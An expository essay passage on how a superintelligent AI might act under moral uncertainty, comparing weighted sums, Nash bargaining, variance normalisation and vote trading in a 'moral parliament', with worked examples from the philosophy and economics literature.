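A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion suggested the life of a typical person as a version of the third kind. This person is kind to her family, gives a little to good causes, tells white lies and cheats slightly on her taxes. No moral theory would have to accept anything worse than that life. It is harder to say what a typical life would be for a superintelligence.

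The choice matters a good deal. For the example with the 0.7 compromise, this table shows the chance that the first theory gets its favourite option; the compromise wins the rest of the time.

| Credence in the first theory | Weighted sum of the scores | Bargain from worst outcomes | Bargain from random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 80% | 100% | 33% | 64% |
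| 90% | 100% | 67% | 84% |

If the disagreement point is a random dictator, the compromise is certain to win only when the credences lie between about 44% and 56%. A higher credence now raises both a theory's exponent and its expected payoff without a deal. When the first theory has 70% credence, changing the disagreement point from the worst outcomes to the random dictator helps it as much as 12 extra delegates would. Whoever sets an AI's disagreement point therefore has much of the power that comes with setting its credences.

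### Does the weighted sum miss compromises?

In the table, the weighted sum picks the compromise at 50% and 60% credence, just as the bargain from worst outcomes does. Newberry and Ord nevertheless give a geometric argument that weighted sums tend towards extremes. We can plot each option on a chart, with its choiceworthiness on one theory along the horizontal axis and on the other theory up the vertical axis. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and the intertheoretic comparison. The best option is the first one this line touches as it slides in from the top right, with its slope fixed. If option A is at the upper left and option B at the lower right, the line will usually touch one of them first. A compromise above the straight line from A to B wins only for a narrow range of slopes, and a compromise below it never wins. That is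 why, in the earlier example with 70 and 30 delegates, a compromise worth 5 to each party could not win with any weights.

The argument about options below the line depends on ruling out lotteries. Suppose A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a compromise is worth 0.4 on both. Tossing a fair coin between A and B is worth 0.5 on both theories, so both delegations would prefer the coin toss to the compromise. If lotteries are available, Nash bargaining would not select this compromise either.

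The argument about options above the line is stronger, because it concerns how the theories' scores are scaled. In the example with the 0.7 compromise, suppose one unit on the second theory matters three times as much as one unit on the first. At even credences, the compromise now has a weighted sum of 1.4 and loses to the second theory's favourite, which has 1.5. The outcome of bargaining stays the same. The weighted sum selects the compromise only if someone has first put the two theories' scores on roughly equal scales.

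Variance normalisation is the main proposal for doing so. For each theory, one calculates the variance of its scores across the options, which is their average squared distance from the mean, and divides the scores by the square root of that variance. Every theory's scores then have the same spread, and one applies the weighted sum as usual. The aim is for theories with equal credence to have equal influence. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a large number gives it no extra influence, because the division cancels the multiplication. The differences between some options can be made larger only by making others smaller. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compared several ways of rescaling and found this one the most promising.

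It has a weakness, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with an example about charitable grants. Abdullah is choosing between four applications and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism, one counting all sentient species and the other only humans.

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
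| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Cash is better than the rat experiments on both theories, so nobody would fund them, but including them changes the decision under variance normalisation. At even credences, disease eradication wins if the rat experiments are left out. Including them increases the spread of the first theory's scores about sevenfold. The disease programme's normalised advantage for animals then shrinks to less than its small disadvantage for humans, so cash wins.

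But bargaining can lead to the same mistake. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory, adding the rat experiments lowers it from 10 to −50 for the first theory. The product is then 60 × 10 = 600 for the cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease programme, so the cash wins. (Equal exponents don't affect the order.) Both methods can avoid the problem by excluding any option that is worse than another on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the two methods are about equally good on this point.

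### Two decisions and Harsanyi's theorem

In the *Polymath-style attack* discussion in 2014, Cotton-Barratt described a case in which bargaining and normalised sums must give different results. An agent will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. The delegates must agree beforehand on a plan for both choices. On the first theory, A is better than B by 2 and C is better than D by 1. On the second, B is better than A by 1 and D is better than C by 2. The theories are mirror images, so any rescaling that ignores labels, including variance normalisation, must scale both by the same factor.

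Let *p* be the credence in the first theory. The weighted sum picks A over B if 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above one third. It picks C over D if *p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is between one third and two thirds, it picks A and D, so each theory gets its preferred option in the choice where it assigns higher stakes.

For the bargain, Cotton-Barratt took the random dictator as the disagreement point, which is worth 1.5*p* to the first theory and 1.5(1 − *p*) to the second. Suppose the delegates agree on A for certain and on C with probability *y*. The plan is worth 1 + *y*/2 to the first theory and 1 − *y* to the second. With the credences as exponents, the product is largest when

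*y* = −1.5*p*² + 4.5*p* − 2

as long as *p* is at least about 0.54. At a credence of 0.6, the weighted sum picks D outright, while the bargain gives C a 16% chance. At 0.7, the sum picks C outright, while the bargain gives it 41.5%. Some of this is due to the disagreement point. Starting from the worst outcomes instead, the bargain would pick D outright at 0.6 and give C only a 10% chance at 0.7. But the weighted sum always switches all at once, and the bargain moves by degrees.

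A weighted sum could imitate the bargain only if the intertheoretic comparison changed every time the credences did. The sum would leave the choice between C and D to chance only if it rated them exactly equal. At a credence of 0.6, that requires one unit on the first theory to be worth 1.33 units on the second, and at 0.7 about 0.86.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes this look like a defect. Suppose that the decision-maker and every moral theory each rank lotteries by expected value, and that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever all the theories do. The theorem implies that she must be maximising a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with fixed, non-negative weights.

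The theorem does not determine the weights. An agent that always follows its favourite theory satisfies it by giving that theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Harsanyi applied the theorem to people's welfare and took it to support utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen and others objected to that step, as Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Hänni and Popper (2023) make a narrower point about moral parliaments in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*. Any single Nash bargain maximises some weighted sum, but a series of them may not maximise the same sum throughout, in which case the agent's choices are inconsistent with one another.

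In one example, two theories have equal bargaining power, and the disagreement point is worth 0 to both. In the first decision, each theory prefers a different option, which is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other theory. The second decision is the same, except that the first theory's preferred option is worth 2 to it. The Nash bargaining solution is to toss a fair coin in each decision. Maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' values would permit the first toss only if the theories had equal weights, and the second only if the second theory had twice the weight of the first.

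This inconsistency leaves both delegations worse off than they could be. Over both decisions, the first theory's delegates expect 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the second's expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the second delegation got its way in the first decision, and the first delegation had a 90% chance of getting its way in the other, they would expect 1.8 and 1.1 instead. Delegates would find such a trade if they settled the two decisions together, but not one at a time.

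*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* draws the same lesson for an AI that combines people's preferences. Unless the AI adds up those preferences on a common scale, it can make a choice that is bad for every one of those people. A defender of bargaining could reply that a parliament need not behave like a single person who maximises expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count the violation as an objection in itself, because any method that differs from the weighted sum must break one of the axioms behind it. The loss to both delegations is harder to dismiss, because it is a loss by each theory's own standards.

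### Coin flips and tiny credences

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own doubts begin with a donor, James, who is unsure whether to fund work against poverty or work on animal welfare. On one theory the first cause is enormously better, and on another the second is. If every pound does as much good as the one before, maximizing the weighted sum means giving everything to one cause, unless the two come out exactly equal. But many people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money.

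If the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory, the bargain splits James's money in proportion to his credences. If he has credence *p* in the first theory and gives a fraction *x* to poverty, the bargain maximizes the product *x*^*p* × (1 − *x*)^(1 − *p*), which is largest when *x* equals *p*. With 60% credence in the first theory, 60% of the money goes to poverty.

However, the formula gives the same rating to another plan, which spends the whole budget on poverty with probability 60% and on animals with probability 40%. Each theory's expected score is the same as before, and the formula depends only on those scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy to flip a weighted coin for the whole amount. If they wouldn't be, bargaining does not explain why they like splitting. The coin flip is more worrying when a superintelligence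 makes the decision, because it might flip only once for everyone's future.

The two plans in this objection tie only because each theory is indifferent between a sure donation and a gamble with the same average. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a similar donor and assumes only that neither theory prefers the gamble. If at least one theory prefers the sure donation, splitting is better for one side and no worse for the other, so bargaining leads to a split. Many moral views would surely object to staking the whole future on a coin toss. If their scores reflect that, the delegates will not agree to the toss.

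Bargaining looks strongest when dealing with fanaticism. Someone may be almost sure that insects feel nothing, yet know that there are more than a billion of them for every human being. If each insect would matter as much as a person, a credence of one in a million is enough for the weighted sum to put insects first. The factor of a billion doesn't affect the bargain, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by a constant leaves the result unchanged. With two options, and the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, a theory with 1% credence gets a 1% chance of its preferred option, however high the stakes are under that theory.

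The same feature can make the bargain too insensitive to stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, who enjoys meat only slightly more than vegetarian food. Most people would say she should skip the meat, but if those are her only two options, the bargain gives a 60% chance that she eats it. The delegates can take account of stakes only within a theory, when one decision matters more to that theory than another and there is something to trade.

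Bargaining is not completely safe from fanaticism either. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores its favourite option 1 and the alternative 0, and a theory with 1% credence scores them the other way round. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, the small theory's favourite gets a 1% chance of being chosen. But if disagreement is worth −100 to the large theory and still 0 to the small one, the small theory's favourite is chosen for certain. The large party gains so much from avoiding a breakdown that one more unit hardly affects the weighted product of gains that the bargain maximises, while that unit is all the small party can gain. This could happen if the disagreement point were doing nothing during a pandemic that is a calamity under one theory and unimportant under the other.

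Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a fault. Some philosophers accept it, partly because a rule that avoids it has to let a tiny loss of probability outweigh any increase in the possible gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first tentatively preferred a weighted sum with suitable normalisation, though they thought fanaticism was the best reason to resist that conclusion. One of their main reasons for preferring the weighted sum was that the outcome of bargaining can depend on whether one treats several decisions separately or together. By the time their paper appeared in a journal in 2024, they considered bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse than the weighted sum.

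### Giving each theory its share

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend bargaining by changing what happens when there is no deal. In their marketplace model, each moral theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the theory's credence, and may spend it as she likes. Representatives make a deal only if both sides do better than they would by spending separately. Because the shares already reflect the credences, the Nash product no longer needs unequal exponents.

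In their first case, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens in her own town. Neither representative has anything to offer the other, so Jane divides the money in proportion to her credences. Maximising the weighted sum can instead give all the money to one cause. Suppose she has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, and on each theory the favoured cause does five times as much good per dollar as the other. If she gives *d*% to deworming, the weighted sum is 260 + 0.8*d*, which is highest when deworming gets everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that proportional division is close to common sense here, and point to large philanthropic funders who seem to do something similar.

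Proportional division goes badly wrong when the causes undo each other. In another case, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, which favours funding contraception. On each theory, spending all her money on the programme it favours scores 10, spending it all on the opposite programme scores −10 and spending it all on malaria nets scores 3. If she splits the money between the two programmes, they cancel out and the score is 0 on both theories, so both sides gain by agreeing on the nets.

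At even credences the weighted sum also chooses the nets, if one takes these scores at face value. The methods give different results when the credences are less balanced. At 70% credence in total utilitarianism, the weighted sum gives everything to the fertility programme, which scores 4 against 3 for the nets. Without a deal, the utilitarian representative would now expect 4 as well, so she would refuse to put everything into nets. The bargain sends about 34% of the money to the fertility programme and 66% to nets. Both sides do better than with the split, and the theory with less credence gets much more than the weighted sum gives it.

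In a third case, a flood traps ten giraffes in one shaft of a mine and twenty canaries in another. Jane's counterpart can block either shaft, which saves the animals inside and drowns the others, or do nothing, which saves a little over half of each group. She gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which all these animals count the same, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

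| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

This case has no shares to divide, so the representatives get lottery tickets instead. Without a deal, they expect 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8, so they agree to that. Under the unnormalised weighted sum, saving the canaries would win by 12.5 to 12. But variance normalisation doubles Kagan's scores relative to Singer's, and blocking neither shaft then wins under the weighted sum too. The case is therefore a reason not to use the raw scores, but it supports bargaining no more than it supports the normalised sum.

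Some choices leave no room for a deal. Suppose someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that this would be a grave wrong. Under the lottery version of the marketplace, she should kill him with a probability of 10%. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The three therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives expect a lottery but the option with the highest probability always wins, as in Bostrom and Ord's hidden plurality count. This version spares the man, but the vote-splitting objection applies to it too.

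The marketplace suits a superintelligence better than it suits Jane in one respect, because a system that is allocating galaxies, as in Bostrom's example, has enough to give each theory a region of its own. But on many theories, what happens in the other regions matters too. A utilitarian who thinks that digital minds can suffer will not be content to prevent their suffering in 10% of the universe. As with fertility and contraception, one representative can then use her share in ways that make things worse for the others, and they would all have to bargain from that bad starting point.

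### What people call a good compromise

Much of this debate rests on philosophers' intuitions about single cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested such intuitions on a larger scale in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They asked people in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals might lower the cost of a medical visit, shorten a wait or a journey, or lengthen lives. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

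In one scenario, one proposal saves the three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per visit, and another saves each group 51 dollars. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Moore and colleagues generated thousands of such scenarios and concentrated on those where the proposal with the largest sum does not have the largest product. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts whose area corresponded to the sum, three-dimensional boxes whose volume corresponded to the product, or both.

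People preferred the product to the sum. When they saw only numbers, 116 of 216 responses favoured the option with the largest product and 37 the option with the largest sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 favoured the product. Support for the product was highest when people saw only the area charts, although those should have nudged them towards the sum. The product also beat a rule that picks the proposal under which the worst-off group does best, and a range of rules that subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum.

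The numbers were hard to read without charts. When the same proposal was best by both sum and product, only 56 of 132 responses picked it, not far above the third expected from guessing. The charts raised this to between 85 and 100.

The findings are good evidence about how people divide benefits between groups, but weaker evidence about moral theories. Dollars and days mean the same to every group, whereas moral theories are hard to compare because they share no unit. The groups were all the same size, so the experiment did not test how a compromise should respond to unequal credences. Asking for the "best compromise" may also lead people to look for something everyone can accept, and they might answer differently if asked what would be the right thing to do.

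The product's success also depends on measuring gains from roughly zero. If the groups in the example would each lose 100 dollars without an agreement, their gains become 101, 201 and 201 under the first proposal and 151 each under the second. The first proposal then has the larger product as well as the larger sum. Moore and colleagues kept the disagreement point fixed, so it is unknown whether people's judgements would shift as the Nash formula requires if it changed.

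The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, including GPT-4, a model from 2023. Like the human participants, GPT-4 favoured the product when the two rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed, its choices in the main set of scenarios were often no better than guesses, unless the researchers explained the steps for calculating the product. A designer who asked such a model to find the best compromise between moral theories could not assume it was following either rule.

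## What happens when delegates trade votes?

The Nash formula gives the result of a negotiation directly, while Bostrom's delegates have to reach one by making deals, usually by trading votes on one issue for votes on another. The formula includes every party's gains at once, but a trade needs only the consent of the delegates who make it.

### Why small theories need trade

A vote shows which side a delegate is on but not how much she cares. Trading votes reveals how much she cares, since no delegate gives up a vote on an issue that is vital to her for a vote on one that is trivial to her.

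Suppose a superintelligence's parliament has 60 delegates for common-sense morality and 40 for utilitarianism. It must decide whether to fill distant galaxies with happy digital minds or leave them empty, and whether to reorganise life on Earth for maximum welfare or let people run it themselves. The parties disagree on both questions. The utilitarians value winning on the galaxies at 10 and winning on Earth at 2, while the common-sense delegates value them at 2 and 10 respectively.

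Under proportional chances voting, each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance of winning. The parties can agree to swap 40 votes, so that all 40 utilitarians vote with the common-sense party on the Earth question and 40 common-sense delegates vote with the utilitarians on the galaxies question.

| | Utilitarians' chance on the galaxies | Utilitarians' chance on Earth | Expected value for utilitarians | Expected value for common-sense party |
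|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 40% | 40% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Swap | 80% | 0% | 8 | 10.4 |

Both parties gain by their own standards. Under the hidden plurality count, the utilitarians now win the vote on the galaxies by 80 to 20. Without the trade, they would have lost both votes by 60 to 40.

Bostrom claimed that even a relatively weak theory could get its way by trading votes. Suppose the utilitarians have only 10 delegates. To win the hidden count on the galaxies, they need 41 more votes, and they can offer 10 votes on Earth in return. The common-sense party, which values Earth at 10 and the galaxies at 2, should still accept. It gains 10% of 10, or 1, on Earth and loses 41% of 2, or 0.82, on the galaxies. But if it cared only four times as much about Earth as about the galaxies, it would give up at most 40 votes, and the utilitarians would fall one short. So however strongly a small party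 feels about an issue, it can win only if a larger party cares much less about that issue than about something else.

Delegates need to be able to trade votes at different rates. In the discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant expected delegates to trade one vote for one vote until each had given up her votes on every issue except the one most important to her. Another thought a fixed rate would be a flaw, because a delegate whose votes are worth little to others should be able to offer several of them for one.

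### When there is nothing to trade

In the single decision mentioned earlier, option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory and a tiny bit better on a slightly more probable one. Suppose the first theory has 49 delegates and stakes of 1,000, while the second has 51 delegates and stakes of 1. The 49 delegates would give up almost anything to prevent A from winning, but there is no other decision on which they could offer their votes in return.

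The participant who raised the case saw three responses. The first was to exclude such cases, but a person might really face a single important decision on her deathbed. The second was to accept A, which seemed "pretty terrible". The third, which looked the most promising, was to take account of how strongly the delegates feel. But if this means comparing the 1,000 with the 1, it requires the common scale that the parliament was supposed to do without.

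Another participant suggested adding dummy bills, which the delegates would believe were real but which nobody would carry out. The 49 delegates could then trade their votes on these bills to get B. The participant admitted that this was ugly, and it is also arbitrary, because whoever writes the dummy bills decides how much the 49 have to offer.

A superintelligence planning the use of many galaxies would seldom lack things to trade. But delegates for some theories may refuse to trade at all. Another participant pictured deontological delegates who always vote for the one option they consider right and never bargain. If such a theory had more than half the delegates, they would decide everything. With fewer, they could lose on the matters they considered most serious, because they would never trade votes for support.

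### The paradox of vote trading

The swap over the galaxies had no third party who could suffer from it. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) surveys what economists know about parliaments with more parties. It works through a 1973 example by the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams, in which three voters decide six proposals by majority vote. In a moral parliament, the voters could be the delegates of three equally probable theories. The table shows what each delegate gains or loses if a proposal passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0.

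| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | All six pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Delegate 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Delegate 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Every proposal has two supporters and one opponent, so without trade all six pass. But Delegate 2 mildly supports X and strongly opposes Y, while Delegate 3 strongly opposes X and mildly supports Y. Delegate 2 therefore agrees to vote against X if Delegate 3 votes against Y. Both proposals now fail by two votes to one. Each trader gives up a gain of 2 and avoids a loss of 4. Delegate 1, who wanted both proposals, loses 6.

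The other pairs make similar trades. Delegates 1 and 2 trade votes on W and Z, and then Delegates 1 and 3 trade votes on T and V.

| | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After the trade on X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the trade on W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After the trade on T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each delegate gains 2 from each of their own two trades and loses 6 from the trade between the other two, so all three end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Delegate 1 could not have protected herself by refusing to trade, because the first deal had already left her with −4.

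Proportional chances voting does not remove the paradox. Each proposal would start with a two-thirds chance of passing, so each delegate's expected payoff would be 1.33. The same three trades reduce it to 0.67. After three more trades, each benefiting the two delegates who make it, every proposal is certain to fail and every delegate gets 0. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Uslaner and Davis, 1975) found that the paradox also arises when decisions must be unanimous.

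### Does trading ever settle down?

The three delegates could agree to cancel their trades and return to 2 each. But the first pair would then have the same reason to trade as before, and the sequence could start again. Riker and Brams suspected that trading would become stable only under strict limits on who could trade.

In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) model votes as paper ballots that change hands. Every trade must make all its participants better off if the vote takes place immediately, and a distribution of votes is stable when no such trade remains. They prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable distribution, whatever the number of voters and issues. If every available trade has some chance of being the next one, trading will eventually stop with probability 1.

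If only pairs of delegates may trade, and they exchange no votes that leave the result unchanged, every sequence of trades eventually stops. The argument uses a total for each delegate, which is the number of votes she holds on each issue times how much she cares about it, summed over all issues. In Riker and Brams's example, Delegate 2 gives up a vote on an issue worth 2 to her for a vote on an issue worth 4, so her total rises by 2. Totals cannot rise forever, because the number of votes is limited. Some trades involving several votes can lower a total, but Casella and Palfrey show that this can happen only a limited number of times. The argument also works for proportional chances voting, where every such trade raises both totals.

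Even when delegates stop trading, the outcome may be bad. Casella and Palfrey prove that if any group of voters may trade, including all of them together, no stable outcome is worse for everyone than some alternative, because they would all agree to switch. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't protect each delegate. Suppose that after their first trade, Delegates 2 and 3 also trade votes on W and V. Only Z and T now pass, which is worth 5 to each of these two delegates and −8 to Delegate 1. This distribution of votes is stable because Delegate 1 has no votes that the others need. Her theory gets its worst possible outcome, even though it has a third of the total credence.

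Trading can also undo a result that most voters prefer. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, five voters begin with an outcome that would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. After three trades they are stuck with an outcome that three of them like less.

These traders consider only their immediate gains, whereas delegates simulated by a superintelligence would presumably think ahead. Casella and Macé report that foresight, under one natural definition, makes matters worse, because in some cases no sequence of farsighted trades leads to a stable distribution of votes. They add that other definitions might give different results.

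The proofs also assume that the value of passing one proposal doesn't depend on whether others pass, but moral questions are often connected. A participant in *Polymath-style attack* gave the example of two bills, "cows are people" and "we shouldn't eat people". A delegate who approves of eating cows but not human beings would support the second bill only if she expected the first to fail. She can't decide how much her vote on one bill is worth without predicting the result of the other.

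In *Trading Votes for Votes* (2017), Casella and Palfrey also tested their theory in a laboratory. They put 85 university students in committees of five, with two or three issues to settle. The students could see how much each issue was worth to everyone and had a few minutes to offer one-for-one swaps on a computer. Trading ended at a stable distribution of votes in 76% of the rounds with two issues and 64% of those with three. On average, students gained votes on the issues where the theory predicted they would buy, and lost votes where it predicted they would sell.

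Individual trades fitted the theory less well. Only 17% to 26% made both traders immediately better off, and more than 40% changed neither trader's payoff. Fewer than one in ten left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they made the trade.

Casella and Palfrey's experiment could not have shown that trading raises total welfare, because they chose payoffs for which the outcome without trade already had the highest total. That outcome was also the most common final result, probably because so many trades had no effect. After reviewing the theory and other experiments, Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading improves on ordinary voting only under strong and rather special assumptions.

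### Promises, order and currency

If delegates trade by handing over paper ballots, there are no promises to break. If they only promise their votes, the order of voting matters. Suppose the parliament with the 40 utilitarians holds its vote about Earth before its vote about the galaxies. Once the utilitarians have voted as agreed on Earth, the common-sense party has no reason to support them on the galaxies. The utilitarians can foresee this, so they will not make the deal. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack* concluded that delegates cannot trade when votes come in sequence and nobody can enforce a contract, but that they could if they sold the votes themselves.

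Human voters partly solve the problem by trusting each other. Casella and Macé describe experiments in which people voted for others' proposals in the hope that the favour would be returned. Early proposals passed more often than later ones, which gives an advantage to whoever sets the order. In a simulated parliament, the program can cast the votes as the delegates agreed. Holding all the votes at the same time would also end arguments about the order.

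Whoever groups the proposals into bills would still have a lot of power. Casella and Macé give an example based on work by Câmara and Eguia. There are three proposals, and each would benefit one voter by 3 and harm the other two by 2 each. If voted on separately, each proposal loses two to one. A single bill containing all three would leave everyone worse off by 1, so it would fail too. But an agenda setter can split each proposal in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Each bill benefits two voters by 0.5 and harms the third by 2, so it passes two to one. Together the bills enact all three proposals and leave every voter worse off by 1. The agenda setter has produced a result like Riker and Brams's without any voter trading votes.

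Delegates could buy and sell votes for a common currency instead of swapping them for other votes. The *Polymath-style attack* discussion suggested using units of "total say in the parliament", such as a 1% chance that a delegate's theory decides everything. Prices would show how much each delegate cared about an issue.

Under majority voting, such a market may have no price at which supply equals demand, because a vote is valuable only if it can change the result. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) studies this problem. In one case, Ann and Alex favour the same option, which is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex, and Bob favours another, which is worth 30 to him. Bob needs one more vote, but there is no price at which exactly one vote is for sale. Below 10 nobody sells, and above 12 both Ann and Alex want to. If the price is 11, Alex will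 sell, but Bob then has a majority, so Ann's vote is useless to her and she wants to sell as well.

In a market for votes, supply can match demand on average if voters choose at random whether to buy or sell. But in the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues found, any trade leaves one voter with a majority of the votes. In a large electorate, the outcomes are worse on average than under ordinary majority voting.

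Under proportional chances voting, every vote is worth something, so this problem disappears. Casella and Macé discuss two models in which a group's influence is proportional to its votes. If voters do not know each other's preferences and the two sides are alike, trading leaves everyone at least as well off on average. If they do know, one voter on each side buys all the votes, and the result can be worse than with no trade. The discussion proposed making delegates display their true preferences to stop them from exaggerating, but this would put a parliament in the second situation.

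Another option is to stop delegates trading with each other and let them move their own votes between issues. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) describes a system that gives each committee member a fixed number of votes to spread over a series of decisions. A member can save votes for what matters most to her without a partner, so two members cannot make a private deal at a third's expense. Casella and Macé find such schemes more promising than trade. They report a survey in which about 600 Californians used either storable votes or a related system on four proposed ballot measures. In simulated elections based on the answers, both systems achieved at least 80% of the available improvement in total welfare. Some designers of learning agents have also used voting budgets. A budget doesn't help when there is only one decision, because there is nothing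 to save votes for.

### Deals made before the facts are known

Another reply to the single-decision case was to have the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise. Suppose the case with stakes of 1,000 and 1 is as likely as its mirror image, in which the second theory has 1,000 at stake and the first has 1. Without a deal, a lottery weighted by votes gives the first theory's delegates an expected value of about 245 and the second's about 255. If they agree in advance that each theory will get its way in the case that matters more to it, they can expect 500 each. The deal doesn't require a common scale, and the second theory's delegates gain from it as long as the probability of the mirror image is more than about one in a thousand.

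The same kind of deal can commit a parliament to something it would later regret. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, made this point in 2014 and returned to it in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. In Dai's example, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10^120 computing operations or an unimaginably larger number. Tom promises Eve his entire $1 million fortune if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Both are happy with the deal, because Eve stands to gain ten times what she could lose and Tom believes that money could do vastly more good in the large universe.

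Delegates could make the same deal with votes. Suppose 50 of a parliament's 100 delegates represent a theory on which the stakes are more than 50 times as high in the large universe. Under proportional chances voting, they would gain by giving up all 50 of their votes in the small universe for one extra vote in the large one. Delegates of theories on which size makes no difference would gladly accept.

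When Dai wrote, the best estimate was that the universe is the small one. A parliament that had made this deal would now have no delegates voting for the theory, even though its credence in the theory was still 50%. It would therefore largely ignore astronomical waste, the value lost when resources that could support good lives go unused. Dai still cared about that waste, and suspected that either no such parliament had been operating or its delegates had not been clever enough to make the deal, though a superintelligence's delegates might well be.

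Starting the parliament only once the facts are in may not be safer, because some decision theories tell an agent to honour bargains it would have wanted to make earlier, even if it never made them. A superintelligence that followed one of them might still give up on the moral theory. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* notes that a total utilitarian may not accept this reasoning. A ban on early deals also takes away a gamble that every theory's delegates wanted when they knew less.

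### What a designer can rule out

A designer can prevent some of these failures through the parliament's rules. Binding promises remove the need for trust between delegates, and simultaneous voting removes the effects of vote order. A fixed rule for grouping issues limits an agenda setter's power, though someone still has to write the rule. Forbidding blackmail, as Bostrom wanted to do, is harder, because the designer must first define how a threat differs from an ordinary offer.

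A designer could also restrict how the delegates think. One participant in *Polymath-style attack* worried that intelligent delegates would find moves nobody had foreseen, and suggested making them follow a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. Casella and Palfrey's theorems suggest one possible algorithm, in which delegates consider only immediate gains, any group can trade, and the program chooses the next trade at random. If the issues were unconnected and decided by majority vote, trading would eventually stop, and no other outcome would be better for every delegate.

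None of this gives a delegate anything to offer when there is only one decision, or stops two delegates from trading at the expense of a third. The designer could prevent trades like that by requiring every party's consent to every trade. In Riker and Brams's example, all six proposals would then pass, and no other outcome or lottery would give all three delegates more than 2. The Nash bargaining solution would give the same result if the disagreement point were the vote without trades. But a consent rule would not have prevented the deal over the size of the universe, because every party would have agreed to it.

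## Can delegates gain by threatening or wanting harm?

In the trades described so far, delegates won support by offering votes on other issues. A delegate could also win support by offering not to do something terrible. She might threaten an outcome that is bad even by her own theory, only to extract concessions. Or she might sincerely believe, based on her theory, that an outcome the others dread is good. A ban on blackmail addresses only the first case.

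### Threats and tough offers

Suppose a parliament has 80 delegates for one theory and 20 for another, and uses proportional chances voting.

| Option | Value to the 80 | Value to the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| Ruin | −100 | 0 |

If all the delegates vote for their favourites, the larger party expects 8.8 and the smaller 3.6. Now suppose the 20 delegates in the smaller party threaten to vote for ruin unless everyone votes for B. Carrying out the threat would lower their own expected value by 2, but it would lower the larger party's by 20.8, to −12. B is worth 4 to the larger party, so it gives in if it believes the threat.

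In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom stipulated that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but admitted that he and Ord had no full specification of what this meant. Yudkowsky, who joined the same discussion, thought the main difficulty was setting up delegates who don't negotiate quite like real agents, since none of them should threaten an extremely negative policy to gain leverage over the rest. Another participant expected that if one delegate could threaten to vote down something important, the others would be desperate to bargain for her vote, unless the rules made a lone vote harmless. Majority voting usually makes it harmless, but under proportional chances voting every vote changes the odds.

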